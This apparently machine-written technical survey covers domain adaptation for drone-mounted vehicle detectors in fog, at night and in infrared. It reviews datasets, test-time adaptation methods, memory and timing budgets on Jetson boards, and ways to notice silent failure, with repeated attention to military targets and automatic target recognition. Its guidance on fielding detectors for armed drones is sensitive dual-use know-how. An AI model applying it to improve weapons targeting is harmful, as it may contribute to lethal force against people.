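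A vehicle's size in the image depends on the camera and the altitude. For a camera pointing straight down,

length in pixels = (vehicle length · focal length · image width in pixels) / (altitude · sensor width)

A camera with a 12-millimetre lens and a sensor 17.3 millimetres wide that records 3,840 pixels across is much like the main camera of the DJI Mavic 3 Pro, a small commercial drone. From 100 metres, a 5-metre vehicle is (5 · 12 · 3,840) / (100 · 17.3) = 133 pixels long in its images. Many detectors first shrink the image, often to a width of 640 pixels, then compute features on coarser grids, typically with one cell for every 8, 16 or 32 pixels.

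| Altitude | Original image | Shrunk to 640 pixels wide | Finest grid | Coarsest grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 133 pixels | 22 pixels | 2.8 cells | 0.7 cells |
| 1,000 m | 13 pixels | 2.2 pixels | 0.3 cells | 0.07 cells |

From 1,000 metres, the vehicle is shorter than a single cell even on the finest grid, so its features mix with those of the road. Cutting the full image into tiles avoids shrinking it, and the vehicle then spans 1.7 cells, but each frame needs 24 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels and roughly 24 times the computing. A lens with ten times the focal length would restore the vehicle's length to 133 pixels, but the camera would cover a strip 144 metres wide instead of 1.4 kilometres.

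Small errors in position also matter more when boxes are small. If a vehicle measures 13 by 5 pixels and the detector's box is shifted two pixels along the shorter side, the overlap falls to 0.43, below the 0.5 that AP50 requires, and the detection counts as wrong. The same error would hardly matter at 100 metres, where the vehicle covers more pixels.

In aerial images, vehicles point in every direction. A vehicle 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, standing diagonally in the picture, fills only 41% of an upright bounding box, and the rest is ground or neighbouring vehicles. Some drone datasets therefore use oriented boxes, which turn with the object. The view from above also hides wheels and windows. *DroneFINE* (2026) shows a vision-language detector mistaking dumpsters for cars.

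Haze affects the whole picture, because nothing on the ground is closer to the drone than its altitude. In the first section's example fog, a camera 100 metres overhead receives only 14% of a vehicle's contrast. If the camera tilts to 30 degrees below the horizon, the centre of its picture is 200 metres away and only 2% of the contrast remains. But when the camera looks straight down, most objects are at similar distances, so uniform haze weakens them fairly evenly, and recomputed normalisation statistics can correct that kind of loss.

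At night, a drone over open country may have no light from street lamps or headlights, so it needs long exposures, which cause blur. A drone flying at 15 metres a second moves half a metre during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. At an altitude of 100 metres, this blurs the ground by 13 pixels with the camera described above. A stabilised camera can reduce this blur by turning to follow a point on the ground, but vehicles moving across the scene still blur.

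### The available images

Research on drone images usually starts with VisDrone and UAVDT. In *HazyDet*, which introduced the main drone dataset for haze, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that such collections consist mostly of clear-weather images. They applied the fog formula to 11,000 clear drone images, using estimated distances and a random haze density for each image. They also photographed 600 scenes in real fog.

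*Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) introduced DroneVehicle, a dataset that pairs colour and infrared images of the same scenes. *HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of the same name that contains only infrared images. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CODrone, the largest recent dataset with real night images, filmed in five cities from heights of 30, 60 and 100 metres.

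| Dataset | Images | Conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | about 10,000 | Mostly clear, day and night | Boxes, 10 classes |
| UAVDT | about 37,000 | Mostly clear | Boxes, 3 classes |
| DroneVehicle | 28,439 colour and infrared pairs | Day to night | Oriented boxes, 5 vehicle classes |
| HIT-UAV | 2,898 infrared | High altitude | Upright and oriented boxes, people and vehicles |
| HazyDet, computed part | 11,000 | Computed haze | Boxes for cars, trucks and buses |
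| HazyDet, real part | 600 | Real fog | Boxes for cars, trucks and buses |
| CODrone | 10,004 | 6,121 by day, 3,883 at night | Oriented boxes, 12 classes |

VisDrone's images also have tags for altitude, viewing angle and time of day. *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs* (2021) used these tags to train separate parts of a detector for different conditions.

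CODrone's night images are real, but Ye and colleagues manually removed frames with noticeable motion blur. A detector in flight has to process blurred frames too, so scores on CODrone may overstate its performance.

Two other recent night datasets are meant for image enhancement. *Unsupervised Ultra-High-Resolution UAV Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2025) offers 1,000 dark images and 1,000 daytime images of other scenes, filmed with a stabilised camera to limit blur. *AeroLLE* (2026) pairs 1,200 real night images with computer-generated daylight versions. Researchers still depend on simulators for a wider range of weather. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images with rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves.

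### From clear air to haze

*Teaching in adverse scenes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain. The team, a different one from that behind Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, trained a transformer-based detector, Deformable DETR, on labelled clear images and unlabelled synthetic hazy images from HazyDet. A teacher model labels the hazy images for a student model, using a separate confidence threshold for each class. The student must also reconstruct hidden parts of its feature maps. Training increases the hidden share when the loss is falling and reduces it when it is not.

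On 2,000 test images with synthetic haze, adaptation raised AP50 from 34.6 for the source-only model to 66.9. AP50 for trucks rose from 13.6 to 44.9. Four earlier adaptation methods scored between 64.0 and 65.8 overall, so the new method improved on them by only 1.1 to 2.9 points.

The 32-point gain is four times the 7.7 points that Kay and colleagues measured over a strong baseline on Foggy Cityscapes, but the two figures are not comparable, because much of the larger gain probably reflects a weak starting model. The source-only model in *Teaching in adverse scenes* scored 34.6 AP50. Feng and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on clear drone images alone, and it scored 39.5 on the computed haze. They apparently used a stricter measure, which averages precision over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so its AP50 would have been higher. The choice of network does not explain the lower score,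 since Deformable DETR did slightly better than Faster R-CNN when Feng and colleagues trained both on labelled hazy images.

Chen and colleagues also report that their detector beat several detectors trained with haze labels. Some of the supervised scores in their table are identical to those in *HazyDet*, so they seem to have compared their own AP50 with other detectors' results on the stricter measure. On the stricter measure, their adapted detector scored 38.1, while the Deformable DETR that Feng and colleagues trained with labels scored 51.5.

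The five adapted detectors did much worse in real fog. Chen and colleagues ran them on HazyDet's 600 real images without further training, and all scored between 35.5 and 37.7 AP50. They give no source-only score for these images, so the results don't show whether, or how much, adaptation helped. In one scene with snow and fog, every detector missed the buses. Snow had settled on the vehicles, and drone images show mainly their roofs.

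Feng and colleagues' tests also show that results in computed haze are a poor guide to results in real fog. On the stricter measure, the dark channel prior raised the clear-weather Faster R-CNN's score by 4.5 points in computed haze but lowered it by 0.9 in real fog. The best of nine dehazers raised the Faster R-CNN's score in real fog from 21.5 to 24.2. VFNet, another detector, scored 49.5 in computed haze after training on labelled images of it, but only 25.6 in real fog. Further training on 400 labelled photographs of real fog raised that to 35.6. A force that can fly a drone in fog would probably gain more from a few hundred labelled images than from any of the dehazers.

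Even this evidence is limited for larger vehicles, because the test set of 200 real fog images contains more than 5,000 cars but only 142 trucks and 179 buses.

### From day to night

Few studies directly test day-to-night adaptation for drone detectors. The CODrone dataset has enough night images for such a test, but Ye and colleagues trained their 22 detectors on labelled images from both day and night. The best score, 46.9 AP50, therefore reflects ordinary training rather than adaptation.

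*FlyAwareV2* (2025) comes closer, although it concerns segmentation instead of detection. It trained networks on simulated drone images and adapted them to unlabelled real ones. With the best method for each condition, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 49.7 to 54.2 by day and from 23.4 to 29.1 at night. The gains were similar, but accuracy remained far lower at night. The night test images were also computed from daytime ones.

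More work exists on tracking, in which a program follows a single object that someone has marked in the first frame. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Nighttime Aerial Tracking* (2022) introduced UDAT, a method used to train two daytime trackers further on unlabelled night footage from drones. The success rate, which reflects how well the tracker's box overlaps the true one across frames, rose from 0.437 to 0.469 for one tracker and from 0.453 to 0.483 for the other, gains of about 7%. On a second set of night videos, the gain was about 4%.

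*SAM-DA* (2023) argues that poor training samples limited UDAT, which took only one possible object from each night image and often placed its boundary badly. SAM-DA uses SAM, a general segmentation model, to find many objects in each image. Later papers compare complete trackers, which makes the contribution of adaptation hard to isolate. *DARTer* (2025) tested its tracker on five night benchmarks. *MATrack* (2025) reports a success rate of 0.525 on videos of more than 1,400 frames, a different test from UDAT's. These trackers start with a marked target, so their results do not show that a detector would find the target.

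There is even less evidence on adaptation during flight. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes test-time adaptation as "barely explored in detection". That understates the amount of research on driving but describes drone research fairly well. *AdaptFly* (2025) adapts models across a network of drones, but only for segmentation.

### From colour to infrared

Infrared cameras work in the dark, but labelled infrared images are scarce. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, tested whether colour images could replace them. The team works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and names defence as an application, although the vehicles in its data are civilian.

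Researchers trained several image translators on paired colour and infrared images from three drone datasets, mainly DroneVehicle. They then used the translators to convert labelled colour images from two other datasets, Kust4K and VTUAV, to infrared. Kust4K resembles the training sets, while VTUAV's images were taken from a height of only 5 to 20 metres. The researchers trained an RF-DETR detector on real infrared images from the first three datasets, plus one of the additions below, and tested it on real infrared images from Kust4K and VTUAV. The scores use the stricter measure.

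| Added training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translated by Stable Diffusion | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Greyscale and translated | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Translated by a FLUX image editor | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Training on greyscale images closed half of the gap to real infrared on Kust4K and 30% on VTUAV, even though greyscale images contain no information about heat. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the detector the new places, viewpoints and object sizes. Combining greyscale with translated images closed 69% of the gap on Kust4K and 55% on VTUAV. The FLUX editor made detection worse because it sometimes moved vehicles out of their labelled boxes. An older translator, pix2pixHD, did worse than greyscale on both datasets.

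The experiment provides limited evidence for night use. The added colour images came with labels, so it does not show what unlabelled images could achieve. Eker and colleagues also discarded image pairs that they could not align, most often because the colour image was too dark. In addition, no translator can determine from a colour photograph whether an engine has been running. *Region and Sample Level Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Infrared Target Detection* addresses the harder case, in which aerial infrared images have no labels. However, most such work concerns nearby objects, according to the 2025 survey *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation*.

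### Military vehicles

The main public infrared dataset of military vehicles, known as DSIAC, dates from 2006. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes it as day and night video of vehicles at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The footage appears to have been filmed from ground level, so it can be used to test detectors on small targets but not on views from above.

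*Meta-UDA* (VS, Poster and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included US Army researchers, adapts a Faster R-CNN detector from labelled colour images to unlabelled infrared ones. It extends the feature alignment of Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN by taking trial adaptation steps, measuring the loss on other images, and changing the starting weights to lower that loss. The paper reports mean average precision over eight vehicle types.

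| Distance | Source-only | Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN | Meta-UDA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 32.2 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 100 |
| 5 km | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 26.1 |
| 1 to 5 km | 5.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |

Over all distances, Meta-UDA closed only 6% of the gap to the oracle, an average that includes some losses. At 1 kilometre, the score for the BRDM-2 scout vehicle rose from 23.9 to 67.4, but the score for the ZSU-23-4 fell from 6.0 to 1.5. At 5 kilometres, the source-only model found no vehicles, so adaptation had almost nothing to build on.

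The oracle is also doubtful. VS and colleagues describe its training data differently in the text and the table. They took every tenth frame of each video and used three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. If they divided the frames at random, many test frames were nearly identical to training frames, which would help explain the perfect score of 100. *YOLOatr* (2025) highlights a related problem by testing separately at distances that occur in the training data and at distances that do not.

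Other military studies leave out part of the task. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reached about 72% accuracy when transferring between infrared and colour images from DSIAC, but the images were already cropped around each vehicle, so the classifier did not have to find it. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone images, with classes such as tank, artillery and rocket launcher. But its "thermal" and "night vision" images are computed from ordinary photographs, so they cannot show a warm engine or the noise of a real night camera.

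More realistic data exist but are not public. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses STORE, a European military dataset filmed in snow in Norway and partly in rain in France. STORE includes T-72s, BMP-1s and self-propelled howitzers, but its vehicle class also covers civilian cars and vans, so a score for that class would not show whether a detector can tell a tank from a van. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety.

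There appears to be no public test of an adapted detector on drone footage of military vehicles in real fog, or of unlit military vehicles at night. An armed force therefore cannot use the driving results to estimate, even roughly, the gain to expect in those conditions, and the DSIAC results suggest that the gain could be very small for distant targets.

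## Whether a detector can adapt on the vehicle's own computer

A small drone may fly without a radio link, carry no training images and have only a few watts for computing. Most published results for test-time adaptation come from desktop or workstation GPUs, which can draw around 300 watts. On a small onboard computer, the same methods run much more slowly, and some need more memory than the computer has.

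### Leaving the training images behind

Secrecy is a stronger reason than size to keep the training images off the vehicle. Uncompressed, the roughly 3,000 training images in Cityscapes take up about 19 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, although an archive of military drone video could be far larger. The images can reveal where a force has flown, how good its cameras are and which enemy vehicles it has photographed, and an opponent who recovers a crashed drone could extract all of this from its storage. A supplier may also refuse to share its images, even with the army that buys the detector.

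Source-free methods adapt without the source images, so they need a substitute, and many store statistics. The mean and variance of every normalisation channel in a ResNet-50 take up only 0.2 megabytes, although some methods, such as Wang and colleagues' channel switching, also store average feature maps, which are larger. Other methods take labels from a teacher model, which is either updated from the student's weights or frozen. A frozen teacher cannot drift, but its mistakes are never corrected. These substitutes don't fully replace correct labels, which is why AP50 fell from 64.5 to 59.3 when Kay and colleagues removed the source images from self-training.

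### DSOD

*Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors adapted in this way stay biased towards the conditions they were originally trained on. Its method, DSOD, counters the bias with features from DINOv2, the large pretrained network that DINO Teacher used for labelling.

DSOD starts from a Deformable DETR trained on clear images, whose ResNet-50 backbone computes features at three scales. DINOv2 processes a half-size copy of the same image. Small added layers convert its features to matching shapes, and DSOD adds them to the detector's own:

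fused = detector features + w · DINOv2 features

Cai and colleagues found that the two networks' feature vectors are almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.1, so adding them preserves both sets of features instead of scrambling them. In two dimensions, for example, adding (0, 1) to (3, 0) gives (3, 1), which still contains both the 3 and the 1.

The weight w has to suit the new conditions, but there are no labels to tune it with. DSOD tries several values on a few foggy images and measures how much each one changes the original detector's most confident boxes and scores. It picks the value where the curve of this change against w bends most sharply, then raises w gradually from zero to that value during the first pass through the images. In simulated fog, accuracy dropped sharply when w exceeded 0.4. DSOD then self-trains the fused detector with a teacher and a student, adding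 a loss that pulls the ResNet's features towards DINOv2's, mainly inside the teacher's boxes.

On the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, the source-only model scored 29.5% AP50 and self-training alone reached 39.6%. Adding DINOv2's features raised the score to 43.0%. Adding the extra loss then raised it to 45.5%, and choosing w automatically raised it to 45.8%. With training techniques from DRU, an earlier source-free method, DSOD reached 48.1%, just below the oracle's 48.7%.

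DINOv2 adds a lot of computation to every prediction, so Cai and colleagues also trained DSOD-Distill, an ordinary Deformable DETR without it. This student model has two teachers, the finished DSOD, which stays frozen, and the usual slowly changing one. It learns from both teachers' boxes and from DSOD's class probabilities. If the changing teacher wrongly detects a car and DSOD does not, the two losses oppose each other, which limits the damage. DSOD-Distill scored 46.9%, compared with 44.3% when the two teachers' boxes were merged into one set of labels. It beat the full DSOD on people and cars but scored six points lower on buses.

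These results come from simulated fog, and the gain was much smaller on real photographs. On BDD100K's daytime images, DSOD raised the score from 29.1% to 39.2% and DSOD-Distill raised it to 36.7%, while the oracle scored 66.2%. Cai and colleagues report the best result of each run, so these scores are upper bounds.

DSOD-Distill needs little compute for prediction, but adaptation still takes a lot. Adapting to fog took 30 passes through the training images with DINOv2 running, then five more for distillation. Cai and colleagues give no timing for a small board. The method seems better suited to a field base that has a server but no training archive than to a drone in flight.

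### Why an update needs so much memory

When a network only makes predictions, it can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layers have used it. Training by backpropagation needs many of these outputs, called activations, later. Suppose a layer multiplies its input, 3, by a weight, and the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in the layer's output. The loss then rises by 3 · 0.2 = 0.6 for each unit increase in the weight, and backpropagation can't compute that figure unless the 3 is still in memory.

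*SURGEON* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that stored activations can use more than 80% of the memory needed for adaptation. For a ResNet-50 classifier and batches of 64 images, activations needed 196 megabytes for prediction alone, 2,714 with Tent and 5,317 with CoTTA. Tent changes only about 0.2% of the weights and CoTTA changes all of them, but Tent still needs about half as much memory as CoTTA because every normalisation layer must keep its input until the optimiser has adjusted the layer's scale.

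Large images make this worse. For a segmentation network on ACDC's bad-weather images, Tent stored 4,646 megabytes for a batch of two, and a method that updates all weights stored 9,974. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots and drones, has about 7.3 gigabytes of available memory, shared by its processor and GPU, according to *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026). The full update would not fit, and Tent would leave little room for other software.

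### A frame budget at 30 frames a second

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed fruit detection on the same Jetson board. In PyTorch, the usual software for training networks, the network took 29 milliseconds per image, and preparing the image and sorting the boxes brought the total to about 37. TensorRT, which compiles a network for fast prediction, cut the network's time to 6 milliseconds and the total to between 13 and 15. But TensorRT only makes predictions, so a detector that updates itself by backpropagation needs PyTorch or something similar.

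The SURGEON experiments give a rough idea of what an update adds. On an older board, the Jetson Xavier NX, a classifier took 25.4 milliseconds to process eight small images while recomputing its normalisation statistics, 65.6 with Tent and 522.6 with CoTTA. Tent therefore took 2.6 times as long and CoTTA 21 times. If the same ratios held for the fruit detector, the budget would look like this:

| Set-up | Time per frame | Frames per second |
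|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, no update | 15 ms | 67 |
| PyTorch, no update | 37 ms | 27 |
| PyTorch, update like Tent's on every frame | 83 ms | 12 |
| PyTorch, update like CoTTA's on every frame | 605 ms | 1.7 |

The last two rows are estimates. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel 1.2 metres between frames with the faster update and 9 metres with the slower one.

Engineers could instead run the compiled detector on every frame and update a second copy in the background. The compiled detector leaves about 18 milliseconds free per frame, enough for one 75-millisecond update every five frames if the two programs shared the GPU perfectly. In practice they would slow each other down, and engineers would also have to load the new weights into the compiled version.

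Power is also a limit. The board drew about 6.1 watts when idle. The compiled detector used roughly 0.084 joules per image on top of that, or 2.5 watts at 30 frames a second. In PyTorch, the detector used about 0.255 joules per image, or 7 watts at its lower frame rate, before any updates.

### CD-Buffer Light and the gap between workstation and board

Papers on adapting detectors usually report speed on a much larger GPU than a vehicle's own computer has. To reduce the delay from adapting, Song and colleagues tried CD-Buffer on each of the backbone's four stages separately. In simulated fog with 50 metres of visibility, adapting only the first stage scored 42.5 AP50 and adapting only the last scored 36.9, compared with 44.8 for all four. The first stage also showed the largest difference between clear and foggy features, so they built the Light version of CD-Buffer around it. Over ten rounds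 of changing fog, Light averaged 54.9 and the full version 55.7.

Light processed 36 frames a second on a workstation GPU with artificial input, which would be just fast enough for a 30-frame-a-second camera. No single factor converts that speed to the speed on a small board. *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025) compares four networks on a Jetson Orin NX and an older desktop GPU. The smaller of two YOLOv9 detectors took 150 milliseconds on the Jetson and 34 on the desktop, and the larger took 331 and 45. Across all four networks, the Jetson was between 3.6 and 7.4 times slower. With a similar slowdown, Light would process 5 to 10 frames a second, and probably fewer, because Song and colleagues used a faster GPU than the desktop one in this comparison.

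### Counted operations and measured time

Wang and colleagues report that switching channels off lets their method use 12% fewer arithmetic operations than WHW (449.6 billion versus 508.2 billion). Their method still needs 79% more operations than an unadapted detector, which uses 250.7 billion.

Operation counts also predict delay poorly. The table lists Wang and colleagues' counts next to the speeds Song and colleagues measured, both relative to a detector that does not adapt.

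| Method | Operations | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Channel switching | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| WHW | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
| ActMAD | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |

ActMAD needs almost 50% more operations than WHW, but it runs faster. A GPU can perform many similar operations at once, while small separate steps and transfers to and from memory can leave it idle. The comparison is rough, because Song and colleagues wrote their own version of channel switching and turned off 5% of the channels instead of 10%. Still, a buyer should ask for the running time in milliseconds on the intended board.

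### Storing less, or avoiding backpropagation

SURGEON reduces memory by discarding some of the stored activations. It first runs a trial update on a small sample and gives each layer an importance score, which is high if the layer has large gradients and its activations take up little space. The share it discards is

share discarded = 1 − (layer's score / highest score)

If the most important layer scores 0.8 and another scores 0.2, SURGEON discards 75% of the second layer's activations. This largely solves the memory problem but not the delay. On the Xavier NX, SURGEON cut storage from Tent's 109 megabytes to 22 and the classifier's error from 41.9% to 37.8%, but the time per batch rose from 65.6 to 117.4 milliseconds, partly because of the trial update. A version that updates only the normalisation layers took 78.8 milliseconds and had an error of 37.9%. In the segmentation test on ACDC,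 SURGEON needed 1,403 megabytes and lowered the error from 55.6% to 54.7%, while Tent raised it to 58.9%.

Forward-only methods adapt a model without backpropagation. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs* describes one for quantised models, which store numbers with fewer bits, in this case six. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the method added about 7% to the time per image, and the version that used the least memory needed only 0.17 megabytes more. But the tests on the board used batches of 16 and 64 images, and a detector in flight would normally process one at a time.

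Recomputing the normalisation statistics takes the least computation of the forward-only methods, but it has a poor record with detectors. Zhou and colleagues got better results by changing the word vectors of a vision-language detector, which also avoids backpropagation. However, their detector, Grounding DINO, needs a lot of computation for a small drone.

### Updating only when conditions change

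Weather may stay the same for most of a flight, so updating on every frame can waste energy. Ma, Kwon and Ma (2025), in *EmbodiTTA*, start an update only when the model's predictions become markedly less certain. They smooth the entropy of successive predictions:

E_now = 0.995 · E_before + 0.005 · entropy of the new image

An update begins when E rises above its recent baseline by more than a set threshold. If typical entropy jumps from 0.4 to 1.4 as a drone enters fog, and the threshold is 0.3, the smoothed value rises by that much after 72 frames, or 2.4 seconds at 30 frames a second. Less smoothing would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

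EmbodiTTA then starts from the stored model that was adapted to the most similar earlier condition. In one test, a model adapted to bright images needed four batches to adjust to snow, while one adapted to blurred images needed more than ten. To update normalisation, EmbodiTTA computes the mean and spread from many images, which needs no backpropagation, and trains the scale and shift on small batches to save memory.

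On a Jetson Orin Nano, this cut delay by up to 6.7 times and energy use by 47% compared with other adaptation methods. Peak memory stayed about the same because the board still needs room for an update. The detector may also miss frames just after the weather changes, when its predictions are least reliable. Both EmbodiTTA and SURGEON ran classifiers and segmentation networks, so figures for the time, memory and energy needed to adapt a detector on such boards are still mostly estimates.

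### Counting the frames a slow method misses

Most experiments supply new images only after each update finishes, but a camera in flight keeps producing them. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, supplied images to a classifier at a constant rate, as fast as the unadapted version could process them. A method that ran three times slower could adapt to only one batch in three, and it classified the other two with its most recently updated weights.

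Under a time limit, Tent's average error on damaged photographs rose from 57.3% to 61.6%. The error of SAR, a more elaborate method based on entropy, rose from 56.2% to 63.4%. DDA, which cleans each image with a diffusion model, could adapt to only one batch in 810, so its error rose from 64.4% to 82.0%, the same as with no adaptation. Blending old and new normalisation statistics takes almost no extra time, and its error stayed at 66.7%. EATA, which skips unsuitable images, had the lowest error under the limit, at 55.6%.

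Even this test was lenient, because it assumed that a second copy of the model could make predictions during an update without using extra computing resources. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) allowed only one model and kept only the latest batch in the queue. It discarded any other batch that arrived during an update and counted it as wrong. The results below are for a classifier on a desktop GPU, with images arriving at full speed. CMF was the most accurate method on average when processing time was ignored.

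| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

When images arrived at a quarter of that speed, the ranking was almost the same as without a time limit. The penalty is also harsher than it would be for most video, where neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and a tracker can follow objects across short gaps. On a slow patrol, processing only every fourth frame may be acceptable if it lets the detector adapt.

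Stopping an update too early can leave a model less accurate than if it had never adapted. Sreeram and colleagues also gave each method one second of extra computing time, then froze the model's weights. Accuracy for Tent, CMF, SAR and two other methods fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, because their new normalisation statistics came from too few images. SHOT-IM, which had kept the original statistics, stayed at 32.2%. A drone that stops adapting to save its battery may therefore need to restore its original weights and statistics.

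### Collecting images first

*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested a less demanding schedule, in which a device collects images, adapts once and then keeps its weights fixed. The tests ran image classifiers on a Jetson Orin Nano and on a Raspberry Pi 4B, an inexpensive single-board computer. The most accurate method in most tests, SHOT, groups similar images to produce pseudo-labels. On the Raspberry Pi, its peak memory was 8% higher than without adaptation. This increase was far smaller than those in the SURGEON tests, probably because the images were tiny and the total included memory that the program needs anyway.

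The number of images needed was a bigger obstacle. In artificial fog, SHOT raised accuracy from 61% to 84% after adapting to 8,192 images. Tent and SAR did not improve accuracy with 512 or fewer, and no method worked well with fewer than 64. A drone that saved one frame a second, to avoid near-duplicates, would need more than two hours to collect 8,192, which is longer than most small drones can fly.

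Ground crews could combine images from several flights, but those images would probably show different weather. When Danilowski and colleagues mixed several kinds of image damage in one collection, no method improved accuracy significantly, and SHOT often reduced it. The crews would therefore have to sort the images by weather before adapting the model.

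## Whether failure can be noticed without labels

Before fielding, testers measure a detector's accuracy on images in which people have marked every object. Nobody marks the images it processes in use, so its accuracy can fall without any measurement showing it. The failure is silent if confidence scores stay high and no alarm goes off. Models that adapt can also collapse, reinforcing their own errors until their output is nearly useless. A collapsed image classifier, which should assign each picture to the class that fits it, typically puts nearly all pictures in the same few classes. Most research on noticing such failures concerns classifiers and applies only partly to detectors.

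### Why the loss can improve while accuracy falls

Tent and related methods train a model to lower its entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. *Tent* reported that classifiers are more often right when their entropy is low, according to *The Entropy Enigma* (2024). But entropy also falls when a model becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives each vehicle a score s, positive for cars and negative for trucks, and computes the probability of "car" as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Minimising entropy pushes each score in proportion to

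push = s · p · (1 − p)

The push has the same sign as s, so it strengthens whichever answer the model already gives. Suppose the optimiser can only add the same shift to every score, much as a normalisation layer does. Two cars score 2 and 1, and two trucks score −0.5 and −1.5, so all four answers are right. The pushes are 0.21, 0.20, −0.12 and −0.22. They add up to 0.07, so the optimiser raises the shift.

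| Shift | Probability of "car" for the two cars | Probability of "car" for the two trucks | Average entropy | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88, 0.73 | 0.38, 0.18 | 0.52 | 76% | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.47 | 77% | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.82, 0.62 | 0.35 | 84% | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.11 | 97% | 2 of 4 |

An engineer who watched only the loss or the confidence would think adaptation was going well. Self-training has a similar loop, called confirmation bias, in which a model learns from its own wrong labels.

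### Long runs, small batches and sudden changes

A short test can end before an adapting model collapses. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of artificial damage gradually gave way to another. On the easiest streams, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, against 34.1% for the unadapted model. ETA, which ignores images with high-entropy predictions, beat the unadapted model in a test a tenth as long, with 43.8% against 18.0%, but averaged only 1.1% against 17.3% on the long streams of medium difficulty.

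Small batches make collapse more likely. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on five long streams, on which the unadapted models averaged 36.4% accuracy. The teacher-student method CoTTA averaged 42.7% with batches of 64 images but 16.9% with batches of 10. Small batches give poor normalisation statistics and also mean more updates for the same number of images.

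Long runs of similar scenes are another trigger. If all four vehicles in the example had been cars, every push would have been towards "car". A drone following a convoy might film almost nothing but trucks for several minutes. When Sójka and colleagues sorted images so that the same class appeared many times in a row, accuracy fell even for the methods they had made more stable.

There is less evidence on an abrupt change from day to night. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, note that the labels a model generates to train itself can become almost random when conditions differ greatly from those it was trained on. They tested rapid switching between types of artificial image corruption, not between day and night. Although dusk is gradual, a drone that lands at noon and takes off again after dark meets the change abruptly, with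 weights that may have adapted to daylight.

### An Air Force model that was confidently wrong

The best-known military example of silent failure is a test of an experimental, non-adapting targeting program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. On the second set, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

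Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but the original report mentions only the new angle and the larger number of missiles, not weather, and does not give the number of images. Even so, the case shows why a confidence score cannot be used to warn of failure. An operator who trusted the scores would have expected nine correct answers in ten and received one in four. Fixed weights prevent errors from building up during use, but not this kind of failure.

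### An alarm for the running error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for classifiers that change while in use. It tracks the running risk, the average expected loss over all steps so far:

running risk = (risk₁ + risk₂ + … + risk_t) / t

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Each term refers to the model as it was at that step, after any earlier updates. The user chooses a tolerance for how far the running risk may rise above the risk on clear, labelled images.

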